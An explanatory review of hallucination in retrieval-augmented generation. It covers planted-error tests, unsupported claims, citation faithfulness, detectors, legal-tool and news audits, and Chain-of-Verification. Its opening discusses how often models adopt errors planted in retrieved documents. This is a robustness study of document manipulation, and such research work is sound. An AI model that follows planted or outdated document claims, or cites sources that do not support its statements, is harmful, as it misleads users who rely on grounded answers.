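GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for an error planted in a document in 60.8% of cases. The same readiness to follow documents let it correct 90.3% of its own mistakes. A model that ignored every document would never adopt a planted error, but it would also gain nothing from retrieval. A model can still resist planted errors better than GPT-4o without correcting itself much less, since Claude Opus corrected its own mistakes about as often and adopted planted errors only half as often.

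Models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from their own answer. This helps against absurd claims, such as those in satire, but much less against plausible errors, such as an outdated dosage or a mistyped digit. Models also followed the document more often when they had given their own answer a low probability. This is sensible, but it means that parametric memory offers the least protection against bad documents about rare facts, which are a main reason to use retrieval.

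Following the document can be right or wrong, depending on the setting. If a company shortens its free trial from 14 days to seven, a model should use the new figure instead of the one it learned in training. But a real update and a planted error can look the same in the text, so telling them apart requires a second source or information about the document, such as its date or publisher. In Wu and colleagues' test, the four extra documents made the models less likely to adopt the planted error, but they also reduced overall accuracy.

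### The answer adds unsupported claims

A model can read the right passage correctly and still add claims the passage doesn't support. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in 17,790 answers from six models. The models answered everyday questions using three passages for each, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and bars from structured data and customer reviews. Two annotators independently marked the words in each answer that contradicted the material or had no basis in it, and a third review settled large differences.

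At least one such error appeared in 43.1% of the answers. The rate was 29.1% for the questions and 68.6% for the business descriptions, where some models treated an empty data field as "no". The differences between models were even larger. On the questions, GPT-4 made errors in about 5% of its 989 answers, while the smallest Llama 2 model made errors in about 52%. All six models date from 2023, so the overall average is of little use for judging a current product.

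Claims with no basis were much more common than contradictions, especially in answers to questions. In a typical case, a description mentions credit card payments when the data do not. Niu and colleagues count such a claim as a hallucination even if it happens to be true, because models often get such details wrong and their knowledge may be out of date. Contradictions can be subtle. One set of passages recommended 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, with the best pictures between weeks 24 and 30. The model wrote that the best pictures come between weeks 20 and 32.

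Summaries of longer articles had more errors, with an average of 0.29 marked errors per summary for the shortest third of articles and 0.44 for the longest. Answers to questions averaged about 0.5 errors regardless of passage length. Shortening the retrieved text may therefore reduce errors in some tasks and make no difference in others.

### The citation does not support the sentence

A citation can point to a real source that does not support the claim. On the research questions in *HalluHard*, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search rarely gave a faulty reference, but the cited source often did not support the claim. A reader who checks only that the source exists will miss most of these errors.

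The model may also write a claim from parametric memory and then cite a retrieved passage that resembles it. If the passage supports it, the citation misleads the reader only about how the system produced the claim. But when parametric memory is wrong, the model may attach an equally convincing citation to a false claim.

Changing the passage and asking again can show where a claim came from. If the answer stays the same, the model was not relying on the passage. *ClashEval* in effect runs this test, although it does not study citations. When the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o kept its own answer in 32.7% of cases and Claude Opus in 58.5%. If the document had been left unaltered, the same answers would have agreed with it, and a citation to it would have looked correct.

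Models sometimes answer correctly even when the retrieved passages don't fully support the answer. If the prompt demands a citation for every claim, the model then has to leave out something true or cite a passage that supports only part of it. Evaluations can easily miss this problem. For example, none of Bal and Puhan's four measures checks whether the numbered citations point to the right documents.

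### How the errors add up

A simple calculation shows how these failures combine. Suppose that a system answers 100 questions and finds the evidence for 85 of them. It answers 5% of those wrongly. For the other 15, it guesses wrongly 60% of the time. The expected number of wrong answers is

85 × 0.05 + 15 × 0.60 = 4.25 + 9 = 13.25

About two thirds of the errors come from the 15 questions without evidence. The table shows what happens if developers improve retrieval so that it finds evidence for 95 questions, or make the model abstain more often so that it guesses wrongly on only 20% of the questions without evidence.

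| Change | Errors with evidence | Errors without evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 9 | 13.25 |
| Better retrieval | 4.75 | 3 | 7.75 |
| More abstention | 4.25 | 3 | 7.25 |
| Both | 4.75 | 1 | 5.75 |
| Perfect retrieval | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Either change removes almost half of the errors. Abstention is usually easier to add, but it leaves more questions unanswered. If the model got the remaining six of the 15 questions right, refusing all 15 would remove nine wrong answers and six right ones. Better retrieval lets the model answer more questions, but even perfect retrieval leaves five errors the model makes when reading the passages. The calculation also assumes that the documents are correct. If three of the 85 questions had outdated evidence and the model followed it, there would be about three more errors that neither change would remove.

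Which change helps more depends on the model. On Joren and colleagues' hand-labelled questions, GPT-4o's error rate was 12.7% with the evidence and 15.4% without it. At those rates, the total is again about 13 errors, but nearly 11 of them occur when the evidence is there, so finding evidence for 95 questions instead of 85 would barely reduce it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates were 3.2% and 36.5%, and the same improvement would cut its errors from about eight to about five. These rates come from small samples, but the difference between the models is a good reason for developers to measure the two kinds of error separately before spending money on a better retriever.

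Systems increasingly use agentic search to improve retrieval for questions that require several facts. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system in which one component checks whether the retrieved passages are sufficient. If they are not, it reports what is missing, and another component writes a new query. One test question asks which of the two most watched television season finales was longer, and by how much. A basic system may find that the shows are *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers* but not how long the episodes were. The Google system then searches for the running times and finds that *M\*A\*S\*H* was 52 minutes longer.

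The system answered 90.1% of 824 such questions correctly, even though it also had to choose the right one of four document collections. Google was testing its own product, and a language model graded the answers. Rashtchian and Juan do not report how many of the other 9.9% were wrong answers rather than abstentions, a difference that matters to users. Repeated searching cannot help if the collection does not contain the answer, so the system still has to recognise when to stop and abstain.

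### Why detectors do not close the gap

Another approach is to let the system make errors and catch them before the user sees the answer. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tested this on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth. The detector, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, flagged 740 of the 943 answers in which annotators had marked hallucinations and missed the other 203 (21.5%). It also flagged 176 answers in which annotators had marked none. These results come from the best of five training runs, one of which produced no usable detector.

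If the detector performed equally well on the 100 questions above, it would catch about ten of the 13 errors and wrongly flag about nine of the other 87 answers. But it compares answers only with the retrieved passages, so it could not catch an error that the model had copied from an outdated page.

The system must then repair the flagged answers. Mulakkayala and colleagues split them into 7,926 claims, and a second model estimated the probability that the source supported each one. The researchers compared three ways to repair claims that scored below 50%: deleting the claim, replacing it with a sentence from the source, and having a model rewrite it. In one example, the claim correctly stated that a woman could receive 15 years in prison but added that she was arrested on March 26, a date not in the source. Deletion removed the whole claim, including the correct prison term, while the other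 two methods removed only the date.

Replacing an unsupported claim can also go badly wrong. In an answer about a restaurant, the software replaced a claim about the atmosphere with a complaint about the menu.

All three methods reduced the number of answers that automatic judges labeled as hallucinated. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the share fell from 91.4% to 65.3% with deletion and to 70.5% with rewriting. Deletion kept 64.3% of the text, compared with 80.1% for rewriting. Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that a system can improve its hallucination score almost without limit by deleting more of the answer. They did not test whether readers found the repaired answers useful.

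The repairs also changed 83.5% of the 176 flagged answers in which annotators had found nothing wrong. Of the claims that went to repair and could be matched to the annotations, only 40% overlapped with words the annotators had marked. Some of the other edits may have been justified, because the later recheck of 408 RAGTruth answers showed that the original annotators had missed many errors. For the same reason, the detector may have missed more than 203 faulty answers.

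Stronger detectors miss less but raise more false alarms. On those 408 rechecked answers, four existing detectors caught only 14–27% of the answers with hallucinations, while Yu and colleagues' method caught 71.8%, or 98.3% with a stronger model, GLM-4.7. On their larger set of 2,675 answers, the stronger model raised the share caught from 92.0% to 99.2%, but the share of flags that were correct fell from 78.1% to 66.3%. An operator can catch nearly every unsupported answer if it accepts that about a third of the flags will be wrong. That may suit a law firm with staff to review the flags, but not a chatbot that has to reply at once.

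Detectors that need less computation look for signs that an answer has drifted from its sources, such as low similarity between the vectors of its sentences and those of the passages. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested measures of this kind on 5,767 RAGTruth answers. They worked slightly for the Llama 2 models, whose hallucinated answers tended to resemble the passages less. For GPT-4, hallucinated answers scored as slightly better supported than faithful ones, so similarity in wording is a poor test for models that can imitate their sources well. One hallucinated answer, about cleaning under a laptop keyboard, received the maximum score because its wording stayed close to the passages, although it included information that was not in them.

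Other detectors read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. In *LatentAudit*, Yu, Xing and Han (2026) measure how far these are from a vector that represents the evidence. They report the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen faithful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With Llama 3 on HotpotQA, this was 0.99 when the evidence contradicted the answer, but 0.86 when the evidence was on topic but incomplete. Incomplete evidence, which leads models to guess, is therefore also the hardest case for the detector. The researchers created these cases artificially. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that use a closed model through an interface do not have.

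In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) check names, numbers and other specific details. Their method tests whether the support for each detail survives small changes to the evidence, such as removing the best-matching passage. This is meant to expose false details that seem supported because the same words occur elsewhere in the text. On answers from a Llama 2 model, the method reached 0.88 on the same scale. However, a true fact that appears in only one passage also loses its support when that passage is removed.

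Faithfulness scores can also be misleading. Bal and Puhan's system scored about 0.9 for faithfulness with every search method, but 0.978 with no documents. The software they used counts an answer as faithful if its claims do not contradict the retrieved context, and without documents there was no context to contradict. The answers generated without documents scored poorly for relevancy, so Bal and Puhan warn against reporting faithfulness alone.

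The problem remains when documents are present. A measure that checks only for contradictions can miss claims with no basis in the documents, which were the most common kind of error in RAGTruth, so a faithfulness score of 0.9 from such a measure does not mean that the documents support 90% of the claims.

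## What audits of retrieval-based products have found

People who use a finished RAG product see an answer, usually with links to sources, but rarely the retriever's ranking or the full prompt. Auditors have much the same access, so they ask the product questions and check the claims in its answers. Some of the most careful audits cover legal research tools, whose vendors also made some of the boldest promises.

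### The Stanford study of legal research tools

In 2023 and 2024, several companies told lawyers that they had solved or nearly solved the problem of hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, promised that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in one of the company's Westlaw products. None of them published evidence for these claims. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in the spring of 2024.

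Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large collections of cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only guides and articles that the company's own lawyers write. For comparison, GPT-4 answered the same questions without being given any documents.

The researchers asked 202 questions. Eighty were general, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 were about law that differs between courts or has changed. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of these was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

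The researchers graded every answer by hand. A single false statement made an answer incorrect, and every incorrect answer counted as hallucinated. If an answer was correct, they checked whether its sources supported its main claims. For example, an answer saying that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage would be accurate if it cited *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision on that question, incomplete if it cited nothing, and hallucinated if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. Refusals also counted as incomplete. An accurate summary of an overruled case counted as hallucinated if the tool presented it as current law, because the researchers tested for factuality and not only faithfulness.

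The next table shows their results. The fifth column is a further calculation that leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers | Average words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% | 175 |

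Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer to fewer than four in ten questions, and nearly half of those answers contained a hallucination. Its hallucination rate over all questions was similar to that of Lexis+ AI, but that rate also counts the questions it did not answer completely.

Westlaw's rate is higher partly because its answers are longer and the study counts hallucinations per answer. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's, with the same risk per word, its rate would have been 1 − 0.83^(350/219), or about 26%. On that rough assumption, length accounts for a little over half of the gap between their rates.

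All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which did so 43% of the time according to *Rupp Pfalzgraf Cuts Motion Prep by 75% Using Lexis+ AI* (Blake, 2026). Much of the advantage came from answering less often. Among direct responses, those from Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because the researchers told GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which encourages a model without documents to guess.

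Many of the errors were hard to spot. Lexis+ AI stated that a Missouri law makes unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour, and cited *Byrd v. State*, but the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in that case. In several answers, Westlaw relied on a case that a court had overruled or reversed, but did not cite it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software hides citations to cases that Westlaw's system flags as bad law. If so, this safeguard removed the citations that would have exposed the errors. The causes of hallucinations differed between the products. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of those in Lexis+ AI, and faulty reasoning to 61% of those in Westlaw.

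### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reported the company's complaint that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for research on cases and statutes, "which is not its intended use". LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" remark had been about the untested Westlaw product. Both points were fair, although Thomson Reuters did market the Practical Law database for general legal research. The company then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which had about twice the hallucination rate of Ask Practical Law AI.

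Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, responded in a post for Thomson Reuters. He said the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements. He suggested that the Stanford researchers had included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. He also pointed out that the company warns lawyers of occasional inaccuracies on the product's homepage and tells them to do additional research.

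The objection about the questions is partly fair. Magesh and colleagues made their set difficult on purpose to test whether RAG had solved the hallucination problem, and they do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. Only the vendors know what customers ask. But the rates were also high on general research questions, so unusual questions are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Thomson Reuters' 90% figure would still mean that one answer in ten is inaccurate, and outsiders cannot check it because the company did not publish its test questions with it.

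The companies also disagreed with the researchers about the word "hallucination". Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, prefers "errors" or "inaccuracies", because people often take "hallucination" to mean only a fabrication. LexisNexis replied that it had never promised perfection, only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations. The answer about camping in Missouri meets that narrow standard, since the case it cites is real, but a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" in an advertisement will probably expect more. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* presented the first version of the study as a victory over Thomson Reuters.

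### Later tests of legal tools

The Stanford rates are now out of date. LLRX's *Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel that August. Recent papers still quote the old figures, including *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (August 2026) and *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026). No independent group seems to have repeated the test on the two companies' current products.

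The closest thing to a retest is *VLAIR*, published in October 2025 by the benchmarking company Vals AI, but it covers other vendors. Law firms supplied 200 research questions with reference answers. Vals AI gave the questions to three smaller legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT with web search, and to lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

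The legal tools scored 78–81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. With marks for citations and presentation included, the four products scored 74–78% and the lawyers 69%. These are average marks with partial credit, so an accuracy of 80% does not mean that 20% of the answers were false. The lawyers lost marks partly because their shorter answers left out points that the reference answers contained.

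Specialised legal databases gave no clear advantage in accuracy over the open web. They did help with citations, for which the legal tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT on average. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. All participants struggled with the only question that called for a survey of all 50 states. Counsel Stack timed out, and ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct answers with weak sources. One question is too few to judge by, but vendors sell this service. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes Westlaw's offer to compare the law "from all states with one easy search".

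Vals AI tests only products whose vendors agree, and lets them withdraw before publication. Some vendors that had signed up for an earlier version of the research test opted out of this one. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. The published scores may therefore overstate how well the industry's products perform. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

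Evidence on the market leaders since 2024 is thinner. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender told interviewers that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. For instance, a tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity might describe a split between courts and cite a case that does not mention one. This is one lawyer's experience and gives no error rate, but the Stanford researchers found the same kind of error.

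Thomson Reuters published its own test in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), using 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours on average. CoCounsel Legal finished each in under eight minutes, and experienced attorneys preferred its work to the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of them. The article gives no error rate. Alexander warns that a real case cited for something it does not support can be more dangerous than an invented one, because everything about it looks credible. Magesh and colleagues had made the same argument against the company's products two years earlier.

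### News questions put to AI assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger audit of general assistants, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In it, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer news questions in 14 languages. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025.

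EBU (2025) found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common were missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, which affected 31% of the answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Including minor problems, 81% of the answers were faulty, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

The 45% includes answers in which every statement is true but no source is named, so headlines about it can mislead. The 20% is closer to a rate of factual errors, and means that about one answer in five misinformed the reader on something important. The 31% and 20% groups overlap, since they add up to more than 45%.

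Gemini also pulled the average up, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. Gemini's sourcing was faulty in 72% of answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. Such large differences between products that all have access to the web suggest that how a company builds retrieval and citation into its product matters a great deal.

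The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, from February 2025, in which 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems. The comparable figure in the new study was 37%. The broadcasters hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but no new international round seems to have appeared in 2026. All four companies have changed their models since the summer of 2025, so these rates are out of date.

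### How scoring, graders and questions change the result

A vendor can report very different figures for the same model. Harvey (2026), a legal AI company, announced in July that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.7% on one of its benchmarks and 2.5% on another, the Legal Agent Benchmark, which gives credit only if the work meets every criterion. The gap reflects both this scoring rule and differences between the tasks.

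*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) compares the two ways of scoring on the Legal Agent Benchmark. In an independent test in June, the best plain model met about 83% of the individual criteria. In October, the leading system fully completed only about a quarter of the matters. Such gaps are unsurprising, because a system that meets each criterion with a probability of 0.83 would complete about 16% of matters with ten criteria and 2% of those with twenty, if its failures were independent. Neither figure is a hallucination rate, because a system can also fail a criterion by leaving something out.

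Human graders sometimes disagree even when they follow written rules. In the Stanford study, a fourth grader independently regraded 48 answers and reached the same verdict on 41. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when graders always agree, was 0.77, a good result for such complicated material. Some verdicts are debatable. For example, the researchers counted a citation to an overruled case as a hallucination, although such a case can still give a lawyer a useful place to start.

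The way questions are written also affects the results. Vals AI told the products which jurisdiction to search, removing one of the harder steps in legal retrieval. Resaro, which tested a legal research tool in Singapore, warns in *Grounding Legal Research* that a small change in a question's framing can change the correct answer. A question with too little context can therefore make a good answer look wrong.

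Finally, a product may change before anyone reads the audit. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during testing, and LexisNexis released a second version before they published their audit. On Harvey's benchmark, the best score for fully completed matters rose from about 7% to 25% between May and October 2026. Vendors can also correct the specific mistakes an audit publishes without fixing their cause, so a fair retest needs new questions as well as the old ones.

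## Chain-of-Verification: how a model checks its own draft, and what it cannot catch

The original form of Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) uses no documents and depends on the model recognising errors it has just made. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) found in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* that models can often do this, because a model may answer a short question about one fact correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a longer answer.

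### The four steps

In the main example from "Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models", a user asks the model to name some politicians born in New York City. The model first drafts an answer as usual, listing Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Michael Bloomberg and others. Clinton and Bloomberg look plausible because she represented New York in the Senate and he was the city's mayor, but neither was born in the city.

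The model then receives the request and the draft, and writes questions that could expose mistakes. It asks where Hillary Clinton was born, where Donald Trump was born, and so on down the list. It chooses the wording of its questions itself. If a draft dates the Mexican-American War to 1846–1848, the model might ask when the war started and ended.

In the third step, the model answers these questions correctly, giving Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York City for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg. The last prompt contains the request, the draft, and the questions with their answers. The model uses these to write a new list, which keeps Trump and leaves out Clinton and Bloomberg.

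The same model performs every step, using a different prompt with a few worked examples each time. The verification questions cover what the draft contains, so the method is better at removing a wrong name from a list of politicians than at noticing a missing one.

### Why models repeat their own mistakes

An error early in a draft can lead to more errors, because the model bases each new token on all the text before it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press et al., 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime, then justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. Asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

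ChatGPT and GPT-4 began more than 95% of their answers with "yes" or "no". Neither could work out whether a large number is prime in the single step that produces the first word, so they often guessed wrongly. The wrong word then stayed in the text, and the most likely continuation was an explanation that fitted it. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. When they asked each model about the false claims from its explanations, one at a time in a new session, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

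The researchers designed their questions to make models commit to an answer in the first word, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often such errors occur in ordinary use. Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut the errors sharply, and eliminated them on the senator questions. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, because an early mistake in the reasoning led to further false claims, just as a wrong first word had.

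Errors also snowball in long answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often Qwen3 models made an unsupported claim directly after a supported one and directly after an unsupported one. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim made the next one only 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported, compared with 1.71 times in the model with 8 billion parameters. The larger model still made fewer errors. After a supported claim, 29% of its next claims were unsupported, compared with 74% for the smallest model. After an unsupported claim, the larger model's rate rose to about 50%. A difficult topic could also produce several errors in a row, but the effect remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

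The follow-on errors were also harder to detect from the model's own uncertainty. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of an answer varies when the model writes it several times. It was 28–34% lower for follow-on errors than for the first error in a run, so a model that has already written one false claim can appear more confident in the next.

### Four versions of the method

Because of snowballing, the model should probably answer the verification questions without seeing its draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this with four versions of CoVe, which differ mainly in the third step. The table gives the number of calls for ten questions planned with a single prompt.

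| Version | What the model can see when it answers a question | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The draft, the questions and its earlier answers | 3 |
| Two-step | The questions and its earlier answers | 4 |
| Factored | That question only | 13 |
| Factor and revise | That question only | 23 |

In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, directly below the draft. If the draft gives New York as Bloomberg's birthplace, the answer may copy it. The two-step version removes the draft before the model answers, but a wrong answer to the first question can still influence the answer to the second. The factored version puts each question in its own prompt. This takes more computation, although the prompts can run at the same time.

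The factor-and-revise version adds a separate prompt for each question, in which the model checks whether the new answer agrees with the draft. The final prompt includes the results of these checks, so the model doesn't have to find contradictions while rewriting the text.

This comparison can go wrong, as the paper's own example shows. The draft mentions the American annexation of Texas in 1845, the verification question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. Both dates are correct because they belong to different events, yet Dhuliawala and colleagues write that the model should detect an inconsistency. A question that doesn't quite match the claim can therefore lead the model to "correct" a true statement.

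Another reason to hide the draft is that models correct errors in their own text less often than the same errors in someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted identical mistakes, some as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, into either a user's message or the model's own unfinished answer. The 14 models in the main test, none of which had special training in reasoning, reached the right answer 64.5% less often on average when the mistake was in their own text. They evidently had the ability to correct many of the mistakes they left in their own answers.

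### What the experiments found

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested CoVe on Llama 65B, an open-weight model from 2023, and compared the revised answers with the model's ordinary ones. They created 56 questions from the database Wikidata, such as which politicians were born in Boston, and a second set of 55 from Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films and orchids endemic to Vietnam. They also had the model write biographies, which they scored with FActScore.

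The table shows the average number of right and wrong items per answer. The numbers for the biographies are estimates, calculated by multiplying the average number of facts by the FActScore.

| Task | Version | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata lists | Draft | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| | Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| | Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| | Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |
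| Category lists | Draft | 0.55 | 4.05 | 12% |
| | Factored | 0.52 | 1.52 | 22% |
| Biographies | Draft | 9.3 | 7.3 | 55.9% |
| | Joint | 7.8 | 5.0 | 60.8% |
| | Factored | 7.5 | 4.2 | 63.7% |
| | Factor and revise | 8.8 | 3.5 | 71.4% |

On the Wikidata lists, the two-step version more than doubled the share of right names. It removed 77% of the wrong names, but also 36% of the right ones, a loss that Dhuliawala and colleagues describe as relatively small. The drafts were so poor that nearly two thirds of the surviving names were still wrong. On the category lists, the factored version removed 62% of the wrong items and only about 5% of the right ones. (The published counts for that version imply a share of about 25% rather than the reported 22%.)

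The best result was on the biographies, where factor and revise removed about half of the unsupported facts and about 5% of the supported ones. It also kept more supported facts than the factored version, so the explicit comparison seems to have caught more errors and prevented some needless deletions.

CoVe can also add correct information. In one test, the model answered 418 questions from MultiSpanQA using only its parametric memory. Each question has several short answers; one asks who invented the first printing press and in what year. The factored version of CoVe raised precision, the share of the model's items that were right, from 0.40 to 0.50, and recall, the share of the expected items that the model gave, from 0.38 to 0.46. Recall could not have risen if the model had only deleted items.

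Hiding the draft helped on every task, and the form of the questions also mattered. With factored CoVe on the category lists, precision was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions. In a few examples with ChatGPT, the model tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained, true or not. A question like "Was Michael Bloomberg born in New York?" repeats the error from the draft that the factored version is supposed to hide.

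With CoVe, Llama 65B scored higher on the biographies than ChatGPT, which reached 58.7%, but Llama's biographies were not necessarily more useful. They contained 12 facts on average, compared with 35 for ChatGPT, and therefore fewer than half as many supported facts. The experiments are good evidence that separate questions can expose errors, but the size of the gains probably does not carry over to current models, which write much better first drafts and, unlike Llama 65B, are trained to follow instructions.

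### How much a filter can achieve

A simple calculation helps to explain these results. Suppose that a draft contains four right names and six wrong ones, and that the check keeps 90% of the right names and removes 70% of the wrong ones. The expected numbers afterwards are

right: 4 × 0.90 = 3.6

wrong: 6 × 0.30 = 1.8

The share of correct names rises from 40% to 67% (3.6 of 5.4). About two wrong names remain, and readers have less reason to suspect them because the model has checked the list.

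The same filter has very different effects on drafts of different quality, although it always multiplies the ratio of right to wrong names by 0.90 / 0.30 = 3. The two-step version was almost as strong as this invented filter, multiplying the ratio by about 2.8 on the Wikidata lists, but its drafts had only one right name for every five wrong ones.

In a draft with nine right names and one wrong one, the filter raises the share of right names from 90% to 96%, but on average it removes 0.9 right names and only 0.7 wrong ones. At these rates, the filter removes more right names than wrong ones whenever more than 87.5% of the draft is right. A check is therefore worth using on a strong model only if it very rarely marks right answers as wrong.

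A second check would probably repeat the first one's mistakes, because the same model answers the same questions. If it outputs in the first check that Bloomberg was born in New York, it will probably give the same answer in the second. Repeating the check does little to remove such correlated errors. If the two checks made mistakes independently, the share of right names in the original example would rise from 67% to 86%.

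### What the model does not know

No version of CoVe can catch a false belief of this kind. The model lists Bloomberg because of the belief, answers the verification question from the same belief, and finds that the two agree. Hiding the draft does not help, because the error is in the weights. The check even makes matters slightly worse, since the false claim now appears to have been confirmed.

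On the Wikidata task, only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the separate questions about them correctly. CoVe uses these more accurate answers to correct the draft. However, about 30% of the answers were wrong, and a wrong birthplace can keep a wrong name on the list or remove a right one. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own abilities limit the improvement. They also state that CoVe does not eliminate hallucinations, that it needs more computation, and that they tested only direct factual errors and not, for example, faulty reasoning.

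The problem is worst in specialised fields. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that CoVe may confirm wrong answers in engineering, where details matter and often change.

Tsui also tested how many naturally occurring errors a model can recognise. Mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, in mathematics and in factual answers, were shown to the same models as a user's text. The models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may have been able to recognise more, so this is a lower bound, but it is far below the 67% and 87% in the snowballing experiments, whose questions were designed to produce errors that the models could recognise.

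Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, express the limit as a theorem. It covers any procedure that sends a series of prompts to a fixed model, uses no outside information and computes a final answer from the replies. CoVe fits this description. Let *c* be the question, *A* the correct answer, *p* the trained model and *R* the final answer. Then

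I(*A*; *R* | *c*) ≤ I(*A*; *p* | *c*)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The final answer cannot contain more information about the truth than the weights do, however many questions the model asks itself.

Suppose a model is asked for a stranger's birthday, all 365 days are equally likely, and its weights contain no information about the date. Fano's inequality, a standard result, limits the share of correct answers to log 2 / log 365, or about 12%. The true limit is lower, because a blind guess is right only 1 time in 365. The model can avoid a wrong answer by abstaining, but checking its draft will not produce the right date.

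The theorem allows for improvement when the weights contain the information but the first draft failed to use it. For example, GPT-4 had the information it needed to reject 13 as a factor of 9677. CoVe works on errors like this one, but a user who sees only the finished answer cannot distinguish them from errors caused by missing information.

### Earlier evidence on self-correction

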